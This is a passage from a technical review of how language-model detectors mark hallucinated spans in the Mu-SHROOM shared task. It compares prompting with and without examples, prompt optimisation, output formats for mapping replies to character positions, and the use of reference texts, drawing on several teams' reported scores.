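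Format alone could account for a gain of this size. A reply that a program can't read counts as marking nothing, which scores 0 on almost every answer in this test set. If readable replies were equally good under both prompts and 11 per cent of the zero-shot replies were unreadable, the average IoU would drop from 0.506 to 0.450, which is the whole difference. In Chinese, about 30 per cent would have to be unreadable to explain the difference. Karkani and colleagues observe that the models followed the output format strictly when given examples, but they don't report how often the zero-shot replies broke it.

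Better formatting doesn't seem to fully explain the effect of adding examples. Unreadable replies lower both IoU and the correlation score, so repairing them should raise both. Yet the correlation score fell in Catalan, Czech, Farsi and German when the team added examples. If correlation scores vary as much between answers as IoU was assumed to, the falls in the first three languages are between one and two standard errors, and the German fall of 0.117 is nearly five.

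Shorter spans would produce this pattern. In the Berlin example, marking "Berlin" alone scored higher on IoU but lower on correlation than marking "is Berlin". Most of AILS-NTUA's examples mark a single word, name or date, so they may well have led the model to mark shorter spans. This would not explain why the correlation score rose in the other ten languages.

The team prompted Claude and Llama separately in this experiment but doesn't identify which model's scores appear in the zero-shot and few-shot columns. On the English validation set, when neither model was given another model's answer, Claude and Llama scored almost the same on IoU (0.465 and 0.477), but Claude scored higher on correlation (0.525 to 0.433). If the columns mix models, a change in the correlation score might come from the change of model rather than the examples.

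It would be easy to remove the effect of unreadable replies by using one named model and scoring only the answers for which both prompts gave a readable reply. Separating the effect of the definition from that of the expected span length would require new prompts, for instance two sets of examples with the same errors, one marking longer spans and the other shorter ones.

### Scores above the official ones

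AILS-NTUA's paper reports a Farsi score of 0.753 for its full system, which adds translations and answers from a second model, but the official result is 0.711. The paper's Italian and Finnish scores also conflict with the official ranking. It lists 0.802 and 0.683 for the system, yet Huang and colleagues placed first in those languages with best scores of 0.79 and 0.65. In Spanish, the paper's score of 0.50 matches the official result in ODESIA's *Mu-SHROOM, the Multilingual Shared Task on Hallucinations and Related Observable Overgeneration Mistakes*.

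The team gives no reason for the discrepancy. Its tables report scores on the organisers' test set with the best of several translation strategies, which explains little of the difference because one strategy, translation into English with an external tool, gave the best IoU in every language except English and Arabic. Most likely, the team reran the system, perhaps with small changes, after the organisers had released the test labels. If so, the higher figures are not competition results. The zero-shot and few-shot prompts can still be compared if both columns come from the same series of runs, although a team that can see the test labels may unintentionally choose examples that suit those labels.

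### Winning without examples

The Yunnan University team took first place in Chinese with a zero-shot prompt. *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2025 Task3* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes how the team looked up each question by hand, kept short, direct answers, and gave these to the detector as its reference. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the system reached an IoU of 0.554 and a correlation score of 0.352.

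They explored adding examples from the official data and from two public datasets, RAGTruth and HaluEval, but several problems discouraged them. After they removed duplicates, the validation data had only about 50 distinct questions, and some of the official spans were shorter than a token. The main obstacle was their output format, which required a probability for every span, so any worked example had to include probabilities too. The public datasets often lack these, and when the team tried to add them, they found no sensible way to decide how probable an obvious error should be. AILS-NTUA avoided this difficulty by asking only for quoted words.

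Chen and colleagues report no scores for the few-shot version, so their win doesn't show that examples are useless or harmful. AILS-NTUA's few-shot score of 0.304 in Chinese isn't a fair comparison either, because that detector had no retrieved text and ran on a different model. The order is reversed in English, where AILS-NTUA's few-shot prompt scored 0.487 without a reference, while YNU-HPCC's o1 system scored 0.481 and came 15th. Chen and colleagues suspect that the English score suffered from their lookups, which failed or returned overlong text for 12 English questions but only four Chinese ones.

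The same zero-shot approach gave very different results on other models. In Chinese, Claude 3.5 scored 0.477, Gemini 0.327 and DeepSeek V3 0.122. The gap between o1 and DeepSeek V3 is more than four times the largest gain that AILS-NTUA got from examples. Claude's score was good enough for fifth place, but marking every character also scores 0.477, and Claude's correlation score was only 0.080. The team found that its models tended to mark whole sentences, which lowers the score only slightly in Chinese because nearly half of the text belongs to a hallucinated span. Examples with short spans would be an obvious way to discourage this.

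### Examples as a way to get readable replies

In *NLP_CIMAT at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Stack-Sánchez, Alvarez-Carmona and López-Monroy (2025) of the Mathematics Research Center (CIMAT) in Mexico used examples in every prompt, mainly so that a program could process the replies. They first give the model a role, then ask it to repeat the answer with the hallucinated parts highlighted. They then provide three examples, one with a single hallucination, one with several, and one with none.

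The example without a hallucination fills a gap in AILS-NTUA's set by showing the model that it can leave an answer unmarked. Mu-SHROOM has too few answers without hallucinations to test whether this helps.

The team tested its prompts only in Spanish and English because it lacked time and money. One version of the prompt included the full text of a Wikipedia page. To find the page, the team searched for the question together with the word "Wikipedia" and took the first Wikipedia link.

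| Model and language | IoU without page | IoU with page | Correlation without page | Correlation with page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Spanish | 0.518 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.523 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Spanish | 0.267 | 0.353 | 0.253 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4o, English | 0.434 | 0.457 | 0.415 | 0.370 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 0.299 | 0.328 | 0.291 | 0.341 |

Stack-Sánchez and colleagues' best Spanish entry came second, which they take as evidence that in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) works for the task. But they never ran the same prompt without the examples, so the result could equally be due to the model, GPT-4o. In English, the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo scored below the mark-all baseline of 0.349 even with three examples and a Wikipedia page.

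The results from NLP_CIMAT and AILS-NTUA also don't show which set of examples is better, since each team leads in one language by more than 0.05. Without outside text, NLP_CIMAT's GPT-4o prompt scored 0.518 in Spanish and 0.434 in English, while AILS-NTUA's few-shot prompt scored 0.454 and 0.487. Examples can also be chosen at random. In *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), the team behind the PsiloQA dataset randomly drew three from its validation set for a detector based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and tested the detector in 14 languages. It ranked words well in German and Chinese, where it had the best average precision of all the methods tested, but its IoU was only moderate.

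### Newer models and sound answers

Models from 2026 may need less help from examples. The best recent comparison is in *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of English answers that a model writes after calling an external tool, such as a currency converter. The detector has to mark text that contradicts the tool's output or goes beyond it. The researchers created many of the errors by editing either the answer or the tool's output so that the two no longer matched. The test set has 11,606 answers, 45 per cent of which contain no errors.

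The scores in the table are F1 values on a scale from 0 to 100. The whole-answer score measures how well the model recognises sound answers and three types of error.

| Model | Span F1, zero-shot | Span F1, few-shot | Whole-answer F1, zero-shot | Whole-answer F1, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 66.1 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.5 | 63.6 | 64.5 | 55.3 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 65.9 | 63.6 |

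In Ivanov and colleagues' figures, adding examples barely changed the span scores, and GPT-4o's rose slightly, but GPT-5.4-mini lost nine points on whole answers. These results are closer to the opposite of their written claim that examples sharply reduced span scores for every model and left whole-answer scores much the same. All three models had slightly higher span scores with examples for text that contradicts the tool's output, the error type most like a wrong date or name in Mu-SHROOM.

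The scoring method helps explain the difference. The team calculates span F1 only for hallucinated answers whose error type the model identified correctly. If examples cause a model to misjudge more answers, those answers lower the whole-answer score but are left out of the span score.

Much of GPT-5.4-mini's loss was on sound answers, where its F1 fell from 76.2 to 63.5. The examples may have made it mark errors too readily. But Ivanov and colleagues also noticed that models given examples often repeated the tool call or its output, which broke the required format. AILS-NTUA saw the opposite effect on format. Its examples are mostly a few sentences long, while ToolHACE examples must also include a tool's output, and the longer prompt may have distracted the models.

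A developer who tunes examples on Mu-SHROOM and then uses the detector on mostly correct text takes a risk that the benchmark hardly measures.

### Automatic prompt optimisation

Instead of choosing examples by hand, a developer can let a program search for them. UCSC did this with MIPROv2, an optimiser that the team ran through DSPy, a toolkit for building programs out of language-model calls. MIPROv2 changes only the text of the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. It needs some labelled answers and a score to maximise, such as IoU. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the search repeats a cycle:

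1. The optimiser proposes new instructions and a new selection of worked examples.
2. The detector runs with the proposed prompt on a subset of the labelled answers, and a program computes the score.
3. The optimiser uses the scores so far to decide what to propose next.

The search is Bayesian, meaning the optimiser estimates how well untried prompts are likely to do and updates that estimate after each trial. It can then use most of its trials on promising combinations of instructions and examples, and occasionally test a less certain one. Trying every combination would take far more model calls.

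With so few labelled answers, the search can easily pick a prompt that scored well by luck. If an optimiser compared ten equally good prompts on 25 answers, and scores varied as much as assumed earlier, the top score would be about 0.065 too high on average. Huang and colleagues guarded against this with two-fold cross-validation. They split the validation set in half, optimised on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped the halves.

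The hand-written prompt already contained one example, in which the answer names Berlin as the capital of France and the reply marks "Berlin" with a probability of 0.99, so the results don't compare zero-shot with few-shot prompts. The table compares that prompt with the optimised ones on the test set, using GPT-4o and the same source of search results.

| Language | Hand-written IoU | Optimised IoU | Hand-written correlation | Optimised correlation |
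|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| English | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| French | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Italian | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Spanish | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Swedish | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
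| Basque (no validation set) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Catalan (no validation set) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Czech (no validation set) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Farsi (no validation set) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

IoU rose in nine languages, fell in four and stayed the same in Finnish. The average gain was 0.024, less than half of what AILS-NTUA gained by adding examples to a prompt that had none. None of the four losses exceeded 0.03, so they could easily be noise.

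The correlation score rose in 13 languages, by 0.075 on average over all 14, even though UCSC had optimised for IoU in every language except English. In AILS-NTUA's experiment, IoU rose more than correlation. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that UCSC prompted its model for a probability for each span, while AILS-NTUA prompted only for a list. Better wording or examples could therefore have improved UCSC's ranking of spans as well as their position.

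In English, the team also tried optimising for IoU, correlation, MaxIoU, and IoU and correlation together. Test IoU rose from 0.55 to between 0.57 and 0.61, whichever target they used. Huang and colleagues suggest that the targets made little difference because the same model proposed the prompts each time.

The gains were larger on the validation set, where GPT-4o rose from 0.44 to between 0.53 and 0.57. But the smaller GPT-4o-mini had already scored 0.55 there with the hand-written extraction prompt. Optimisation may therefore have helped more by replacing a prompt that suited GPT-4o poorly than by improving on a good one.

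When the team optimised GPT-4o-mini's prompt for correlation, the model's validation IoU was lower than with the hand-written prompt in all ten languages, by 0.029 on average. The optimiser improves only the score it is given, so a developer who cares about exact spans should not expect to get them by optimising for correlation.

Catalan, Czech, Basque and Farsi had no validation set, so the optimiser had no official labels to work with in those languages. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the prompts for them. Yet IoU rose in all four, by an average of 0.05, against 0.014 in the ten languages that had labels. The simplest possibility is that the team reused a prompt optimised on another language. If so, the search found improvements that don't depend on the language, and a developer with labelled answers only in English could use it for a Basque detector. The gain in these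 four languages is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but the evidence that they gained more than the other ten is weaker.

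## Output format and the step from reply to marked characters

A language model replies in text, but Mu-SHROOM scores character positions. The organisers store each hallucinated span as a pair of numbers. *Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025) gives the example of an answer that begins "Petra van Stoveren won a silver medal in the 2008 Summer Olympics", with spans 25–31 and 45–49. Counting starts at 0, and the second number is the first position after the span, so these pairs mark "silver" and "2008". A detector that correctly replies "the medal and the year are wrong" scores 0 unless a program can convert its reply into such pairs.

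Developers have used six main routes from a reply to positions.

| Route | What the model writes | How a program finds the positions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The hallucinated words | Searches the answer for them | The words are absent or occur twice |
| Indices | Start and end numbers | Uses the numbers directly | The model miscounts |
| Tags | A copy of the answer with markers around the spans | Removes the markers and notes where they stood | The copy differs from the answer |
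| Correction | A corrected answer | Compares it with the original | The model also rewords correct text |
| Fact mapping | A list of false facts, then the words that state each one | Searches the answer for those words | The second step picks the wrong words |
| Piece by piece | Yes or no for each piece of the answer | Knows them in advance | The pieces are longer or shorter than the errors |

Quotation is the simplest method to program. *HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a typical version, which searches the full answer for each flagged string, records its start and end, and labels those characters 1 and all others 0. Some systems combine methods. In *Ask a Local* (2025), a program scores every word, and a model then predicts the start and end of the span around each high-scoring word.

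### A repeated word on three routes

Suppose a museum opened in March and closed in May, and the answer reads "It opened in March and closed in March." Only the second "March" is wrong. The table shows what happens to several reasonable replies, with curly brackets as the tags.

| Route | Reply | Characters marked | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, first match | March | The first "March" | 0 |
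| Quotation, all matches | March | Both | 0.50 |
| Quotation, first match | closed in March | All three words | 0.33 |
| Tags | It opened in March and closed in {March}. | The second "March" | 1.00 |
| Tags, exact copy required | It opened in March and shut in {March}. | None | 0 |
| Correction | It opened in March and closed in May. | The second "March" | 1.00 |
| Correction | It opened in March but closed in May. | "and", the second "March" | 0.63 |

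Every reply identifies the right error, yet the scores range from 0 to 1. Marking every match for a quotation works if an answer gives the same wrong name three times, but here it also marks a correct month. A prompt can instead ask for the number of the occurrence, or for a few neighbouring words in a separate field, so that the program can find the right "March" without marking the words around it. Huang and colleagues told their model to list spans in order of appearance, which lets a program start each search where the last one ended, but this doesn't help when the only quotation is "March".

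Tags and corrections avoid the ambiguity because the surrounding text shows which "March" the model means. In the UCSC system, a program marks the words that the correction deletes or replaces, so it marks nothing when the correction only adds words. If the model corrects "The museum is open" to "The museum is not open", the system scores 0 even though the model found the error. The score also depends on whether the program compares words or letters. If the model corrects "March" to "May", a letter-by-letter comparison would keep the shared "Ma" and mark only "rch", for an IoU of 0.60.

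### Quotations that don't match

An exact search also fails when the detector changes the words it quotes. In German, the museum answer could read "Es öffnete im März und schloss im März." A detector might translate the quotation and return "March", paraphrase it as "Schließung im März" (closure in March), or normalise the spelling to "Marz". None of these strings occurs in the answer, so the search finds nothing and the detector scores 0. The same happens if an Arabic or Farsi answer writes a year in the digits of its own script and the detector returns "1930", because the two strings share no characters.

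The team from MSA University in Egypt, which came first in Arabic and Basque, tried to prevent such slips and to repair those that remained. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, told their models to copy spans character for character, including punctuation, capitals and spaces, and to keep Persian and Arabic numerals in their native script. They then applied fuzzy matching, which accepts a quotation that is close enough to the target. For a quoted span s and a candidate g, their formula is

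similarity = 1 − Lev(s, g) / max(|s|, |g|)

where Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. They accepted a match at 0.9 or above.

Under this formula, a span with one wrong character passes only if it has at least ten characters. The slip in AILS-NTUA's worked example, "saint George" for "Saint George", scores 0.92 and passes, but "Marz" for "März" scores 0.75 and fails. Many hallucinated spans are years or short names, which fail with a single wrong character. Lowering the threshold would be risky, because "1930" and "1932" also have a similarity of 0.75, so the program could mark a correct year in place of a wrong one.

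Hikal and colleagues credit fuzzy matching with improving their spans, but they report no scores for the system without it. They also don't make clear what they matched the quotations to. Both the formula and the pseudocode compare them to "ground truth" spans, which would mean the annotators' labels. Teams didn't have those labels during the test, so the official system presumably matched quotations to the text of the answer.

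Failed quotations can be very common in weaker models. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) tested open models with 4 to 685 billion parameters on 186 pairs of a Czech or Slovak claim and a text. They asked each model for a JSON list of the shortest passages that support the claim. The older model Mixtral 8x7B gave invalid output for 61.8 per cent of the pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest error rate. Error rates didn't depend on size alone, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters failed about as often as DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion.

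Czech and Slovak nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a model that quotes a name in its dictionary form will often fail to match the text. Jarolím and colleagues don't separate this cause from others. They also calculated agreement with human annotators only on the valid outputs, which may overstate the performance of a model that fails on the harder texts. Mu-SHROOM instead counts an unreadable reply as an empty one.

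*What Are the Facts?* (2025), which extracts the facts from Slovak court judgments, reports a milder version of the problem. The model occasionally altered special characters and rare legal terms, and a program reversed these changes by aligning the output with the original text. Alignment suits long passages, where enough words remain unchanged to locate the passage, but a one-word hallucinated span gives the program much less text to match.

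### UCSC's three pipelines

Huang and colleagues compared three of the routes on the English test set. In each case, they searched the web with the question and gave the model the results.

| Route | Model | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Correction | o1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fact mapping | GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The gap between quotation and correction is too small to favor either, and the two rows also use different models. The team chose o1 for corrections because it had done better at them than the GPT-4 models. An appendix partly separates the effects of format and model by listing a system in which GPT-4o-mini reasons about the answer and a program maps the result by edit distance. This system scored 0.54 on IoU and 0.51 on correlation, so quotation leads by only 0.02 with the same model. The result also suggests that o1 brought no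 advantage on the test set, although the two correction systems may have differed in other ways.

Fact mapping is far behind, and the model can't explain the gap to quotation because both used GPT-4o-mini. An IoU of 0.22 is even below the English mark-all baseline of 0.35. The pipeline has more steps in which something can go wrong:

1. A model turns the search results into a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them.
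2. It splits the answer into individual facts.
3. It checks each fact against the graph.
4. A further prompt asks which words in the answer produced each false fact.

Huang and colleagues inspected the output manually and concluded that the third step identified false facts reasonably well, while the fourth was "extremely unreliable". The museum answer shows why the fourth step is hard. The false fact "the museum closed in March" draws on words from the whole sentence, but only one of them is wrong, so a model that marks every word involved will mark too much. A direct test would give the fourth step a list of false facts written by people and measure how well it finds the spans.

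The ranking hardly changed when the team searched for the claims in the answer instead of the question. IoU was then 0.55 for quotation, 0.53 for correction and 0.20 for fact mapping. The comparison covers only English, so it can't show whether correction suffers more in a language the model writes badly.

### One piece at a time

If a program splits the answer into parts before the model sees it, the position of each part is already known. Karkani and colleagues tried this first, giving the model the question, the full answer and one part of it, and telling it to reply only "Hallucination" or "Not Hallucination".

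The piece-by-piece detector performed poorly in all 14 languages. Its IoU ranged from 0.19 in Hindi to 0.30 in Czech and averaged 0.24, compared with 0.45 for the zero-shot prompt that asked for quotations. The detector scored below the mark-all baseline in ten languages. In Chinese, it nearly matched the zero-shot prompt (0.200 against 0.212), which scored unusually low in that language.

Part of the difference may come from reasoning rather than format, because the piece-by-piece prompt allowed only a verdict without an explanation. The gain from explanations in the team's trial on the 2024 data seems too small to account for the 0.21 IoU gap, though the two scores aren't directly comparable.

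The pieces are a likely weakness whatever their size, which Karkani and colleagues don't give. If each piece is a sentence, one wrong date causes the program to mark the whole sentence. If each piece is a word, the model has to judge "March" without knowing which occurrence of "March" it is judging, and a long answer requires dozens of calls.

The correlation score dropped less, averaging 0.37 for verdicts and 0.54 for quotations. In Spanish the two formats were nearly equal, at 0.456 and 0.464. The verdicts therefore gave some information about where the errors were, even though the marked text overlapped poorly with the gold spans.

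### Tags, indices and quotations compared

Of the teams discussed here, only Liu and Chen compared tags with indices for marking hallucinations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B either for start and end positions or for a copy of the answer with double angle brackets around the hallucinated words. Tags raised IoU on English data from 0.34 to 0.40. If they measured this on the 50 validation answers, the gain is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

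Such a gain is likely because language models process tokens, which usually contain several letters, so they have to estimate how many characters precede a word. In the museum answer, the second "March" occupies positions 33–38. A detector that returns 30–35 marks "in Ma" and gets an IoU of 0.25.

The broadest comparison of formats comes from outside hallucination detection. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, tested tags, indices and quotations on four tasks:

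- finding names of people, places and organisations in 13 languages;
- finding grammatical errors in English learners' essays;
- finding errors in translations from English into nine languages;
- finding words that match a pattern in random English text, an artificial task with many repetitions.

The experiments used four open models and GPT-5-mini. The table gives GPT-5-mini's F1 (0 to 100), calculated from overlapping characters and ignoring the type of name or error. This version of F1 is the closest to hallucination marking, which has only one label.

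| Format | Names | Grammar | Translation | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 80.3 | 41.3 | 27.5 | 73.0 |
| Character indices | 43.3 | 9.2 | 19.0 | 48.8 |
| Indices, with positions written into the input | 85.2 | 32.6 | 24.9 | 83.2 |
| Quotations | 82.3 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 48.4 |
| Quotations with occurrence number | 83.0 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 76.4 |

Plain indices did much worse than tags on every task, which supports Liu and Chen's result. Writing the position before each word of the input removes most of the counting, and it made indices the best format for names. But it breaks up the text, and Semin and colleagues suspect that this interferes with the model's processing of the meaning, especially in weaker models.

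Marking translation errors is the task closest to Mu-SHROOM, since the model compares one text with another and marks what is wrong. Tags and quotations practically tied on it. Quotations did much worse where the same words recurred often, but adding the occurrence number recovered most of the loss. Tags had their clearest lead in grammar, partly because some grammar errors are missing words, which a quotation can't contain. The case for tags is therefore weaker in Mu-SHROOM than in grammar, because missing words have no characters to mark, and names and dates repeat less often than words like "the".

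Unlike most of these tasks, hallucination detection requires the model to copy text that may be false. Semin and colleagues note that models tend to "fix" text while copying it, including by correcting false statements. In the museum example, a detector could write "closed in {May}" instead of "closed in {March}". Neither this study nor the later work on constrained tags measured how often that happens.

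### Forcing the reply to fit

Many model providers let developers enforce a JSON schema, a feature called structured output, so that every reply contains the required fields. This prevents unreadable replies, but a valid field can still contain words that never appeared in the answer. For GPT-5-mini, a schema lowered the F1 of plain quotations by one to five points on three tasks and raised it by half a point on translation errors. Semin and colleagues observed that models sometimes reason briefly before the list if they aren't forced to start with it, and that this can improve the list. A schema prevents this unless the model reasons separately beforehand.

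A stricter method limits which tokens the model can use in a quotation. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program can exclude some tokens before the model picks one. Semin and colleagues' LogitMatch allows only tokens that continue some passage of the input, so every quotation appears in the input. With Qwen3-8B, this raised F1 on grammar from 12.1 to 17.4 when the score also required the right error type. On the other three tasks, it changed the score little or lowered it slightly. The grammar and name datasets put spaces around punctuation, and models tend to remove them when quoting. Llama 3.3, for example, quoted "Saint-Gaudens" where the text had "Saint - Gaudens".

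LogitMatch still doesn't show which "March" is meant when the word appears more than once. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) applies the same idea to tags, allowing the model to generate only tokens that continue the original text or form a permitted tag. After "closed in {", the model can only write "March", so the position is certain. Štulc and Drchal tested six open models on six datasets in 18 languages. The tasks included marking names and translation errors, but not hallucinations.

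Only 56 of 255,312 constrained replies failed, all because the model didn't finish its reasoning or its answer. Without the constraint, the model's copy of the text differed from the original in 34.6 per cent of replies, averaged over the datasets and the models that ran every method. When the model quoted spans with a few words of context, 8.5 per cent of the spans were lost because the program couldn't find the context in the text. Enforcing a JSON schema didn't reduce this loss, which was then 9.2 per cent.

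Perfect copying didn't make constrained tags more accurate than quotations, however. They were about as accurate as quotations in context on translation errors and legal questions, and less accurate on the other four datasets. They missed fewer correct spans but marked too much text. On the legal questions, marked spans averaged 138 characters, against 63 in the gold labels. Štulc and Drchal suggest that copying the whole text makes the model consider every possible span, and that it tends to open a tag when in doubt. This tendency would do little harm on Mu-SHROOM, where the answers are dense with errors.

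A program that tolerates copying errors may achieve much of what the constraint does. Štulc and Drchal gave no credit for an unconstrained copy that differed anywhere from the original, and with Gemma 4 31B their unconstrained tags scored 36.3 on grammar. The constraint raised this to 50.7. Semin and colleagues had reached 52.9 with the same model and unconstrained tags, using a program that estimates where each tagged word should be and takes the nearest occurrence if the text there doesn't match. The prompts also differed, so the program may not explain the whole gap. When a model's interface returns only text, a tolerant program is the practical choice, because both constrained methods need the model's token probabilities.

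### Word endings and scripts without spaces

Formats that work in whole words, such as numbered words, a word-by-word comparison or a verdict on each word, suit some languages poorly. Štulc and Drchal found that 22 per cent of error spans in the translation data start or end inside a word, typically at a wrong grammatical ending, and these formats would mark too much there. Mu-SHROOM has such cases even in English. In the Petra van Staveren answer, the annotators' probabilities change in the middle of "Stoveren", so at least one annotator marked only part of the misspelled name.

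Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a word-based format needs a program to divide the text first, while quotations and tags can be used without one. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) uses tags to mark answers about images in four languages, then converts the tags to character positions. With six worked examples and no fine-tuning, Gemma 4 reached an IoU of 0.47 in Chinese, 0.42 in Italian, 0.41 in French and 0.37 in English on held-out training data. The task and the amount of marked text differ from Mu-SHROOM's, but there is no sign that tags fail in Chinese. The team's full system, which combines several models that write tags, most of them fine-tuned, ranked first on correlation in every language but English. According to the task overview by Vázquez and colleagues, roughly half of the teams avoided the mapping problem by training models that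 score tokens or characters directly.

A correct quotation can still lead to wrong positions if two programs count characters differently. The "ä" in "März" can be stored as one character or as an "a" followed by a separate mark for the dots, and the two look identical on screen. If a program converts the answer from one form to the other before searching, each "ä" shifts every later position by one. Štulc and Drchal converted all their texts to the one-character form and adjusted the gold positions to match. A Mu-SHROOM detector that converts the answer has to map its positions back to the original text, because the organisers count characters there.

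## Giving the detector a text to check against

A detector can't identify a wrong date unless it has learned the right one or can look it up. Vazquez and colleagues gave Mu-SHROOM's annotators a Wikipedia page and let them consult other Wikipedia articles if they recorded which ones. The teams didn't have that page, so some relied on what their model had learned in training, while others gave their model a reference from a web search, Wikipedia or a language model.

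### One model under three conditions

Tufa, Hassan and colleagues (2025), at Huawei's research centre in Finland, made the broadest comparison. In *FiRC-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, they tested GPT-4o-mini on all 14 languages under three conditions. Suppose the question is when a museum opened, and the answer gives 1932 instead of 1930.

1. **Question and answer only.** The detector reads both and marks the errors.
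2. **Own answer first.** GPT-4o-mini sees only the question and answers it, ideally with "1930". A second prompt gives it this answer as a reference and asks it to mark the errors in the original one.
3. **Reference from a search.** Perplexity, a service that connects a language model to web search, writes the reference. GPT-4o-mini then compares the answer with it.

The table gives the IoU for each condition, sorted by the gain from the first to the second, with the mark-all baseline for comparison.

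| Language | Mark-all | Question and answer only | Own answer first | Reference from a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 0.49 | 0.452 | 0.604 | 0.617 |
| Chinese | 0.47 | 0.278 | 0.421 | 0.414 |
| French | 0.45 | 0.409 | 0.551 | 0.609 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.397 | 0.511 | 0.533 |
| Arabic | 0.36 | 0.386 | 0.491 | 0.489 |
| English | 0.35 | 0.388 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Swedish | 0.53 | 0.515 | 0.615 | 0.624 |
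| Czech | 0.26 | 0.300 | 0.388 | 0.456 |
| Catalan | 0.24 | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.637 |
| Basque | 0.37 | 0.471 | 0.534 | 0.557 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.342 | 0.396 | 0.431 |
| Italian | 0.28 | 0.651 | 0.703 | 0.741 |
| Farsi | 0.20 | 0.589 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| Hindi | 0.27 | 0.658 | 0.676 | 0.700 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.452 | 0.542 | 0.568 |

Most of the improvement came from having the model state its own answer, which raised IoU in every language, by 0.090 on average. Replacing that answer with a search-based reference raised the average by another 0.026. With this change, scores fell very slightly in Arabic and Chinese and rose by less than 0.001 in English. The largest gains were in Czech, Catalan and French, at about 0.06 or 0.07, which is roughly two standard errors.

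Even the extra 0.026 may not be entirely due to the search. Perplexity's model also replaced GPT-4o-mini as the writer of the reference, and it may have learned more facts in training. On the other hand, Tufa and colleagues didn't filter the references, so some may have been irrelevant or wrong.

The paper's text doesn't always match its table. According to the text, French is among the strongest languages without a reference, and answering first is better on both scores throughout. In the table, French comes eighth without a reference, and the Swedish correlation score falls from 0.432 to 0.384 when the model answers first. The table is safer to rely on because it contains the measured scores. In it, the mean correlation score rises from 0.45 to 0.53 with the model's own answer and to 0.56 with the search.

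### Why answering first might help

The second condition supplies no outside information, because the same model writes the reference. Tufa and colleagues suggest that the model has often learned the relevant fact but doesn't reliably produce it unless asked directly. Answering first also lets the model produce the right date before the wrong one appears in its input.

The reference answer may not need a separate call, though. Liu and Chen used a single prompt that tells the model to write its own reference answer before marking anything. They also tried moving that step into a separate call, but IoU stayed about the same (they don't give the scores), so they dropped the more expensive version. If the result holds, making the model write down an answer matters more than hiding the suspect answer from it.

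The table also suggests that answering first may help by making the detector mark more text. Across the 14 languages, the gain from answering first has a correlation of about 0.76 with the mark-all baseline, so it tended to be larger where more of the text was hallucinated. A detector that compares two answers may mark every difference between them, including harmless ones in wording or detail. That helps in Finnish, where about half of the text is hallucinated, but not in mostly correct answers. Tufa and colleagues don't report how much text the detector marked under each condition, which would show whether this explanation is right.

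The detector never reached the mark-all baseline in Chinese under any of the three conditions. Liu and Chen gave GPT-4o-mini both its own answer and a Wikipedia summary, which improved IoU in all ten validation languages except Chinese. Since they added both references at once, their experiment can't show which one was responsible for the gains.

### Searching with the question or with the claims

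Huang and colleagues tested the same model with and without search results. On the English test set, their extraction prompt scored an IoU of 0.44 without search results and 0.56 with them, and the correlation score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The IoU gain is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The prompt's wording presumably changed too, since a model without search results can't be told to look for facts "not supported by the context".

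The UCSC team didn't test having the model answer the question first. That step alone raised Tufa and colleagues' English score by 0.10, so UCSC might have achieved much of its gain without a search.

The 0.56 comes from searching with the question. Searching for the claims in the answer should help when an answer goes beyond the question. If the museum answer adds that entry is free, a search for the opening year may return nothing about tickets. But searching with the question scored 0.09 higher on the validation set. That lead shrank to 0.01 on the test set, so the validation lead was probably luck.

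With the correction prompt and o1, claims did better on the validation set (0.55 against 0.52). Huang and colleagues suspect that a reasoning model can make better use of the extra information, but the advantage disappeared on the test set.

Searching for claims could even lower the score on Mu-SHROOM. If the museum's own website confirms that entry is free, the detector will leave "free" unmarked and lose points if the annotators marked the word because their page doesn't mention free entry. This behaviour would usually be an advantage in everyday use.

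The team also tested GPT-4o-mini with and without context on the ten validation sets, this time searching with the question in its original language.

| Language | IoU without context | IoU with context |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.436 | 0.573 |
| English | 0.414 | 0.550 |
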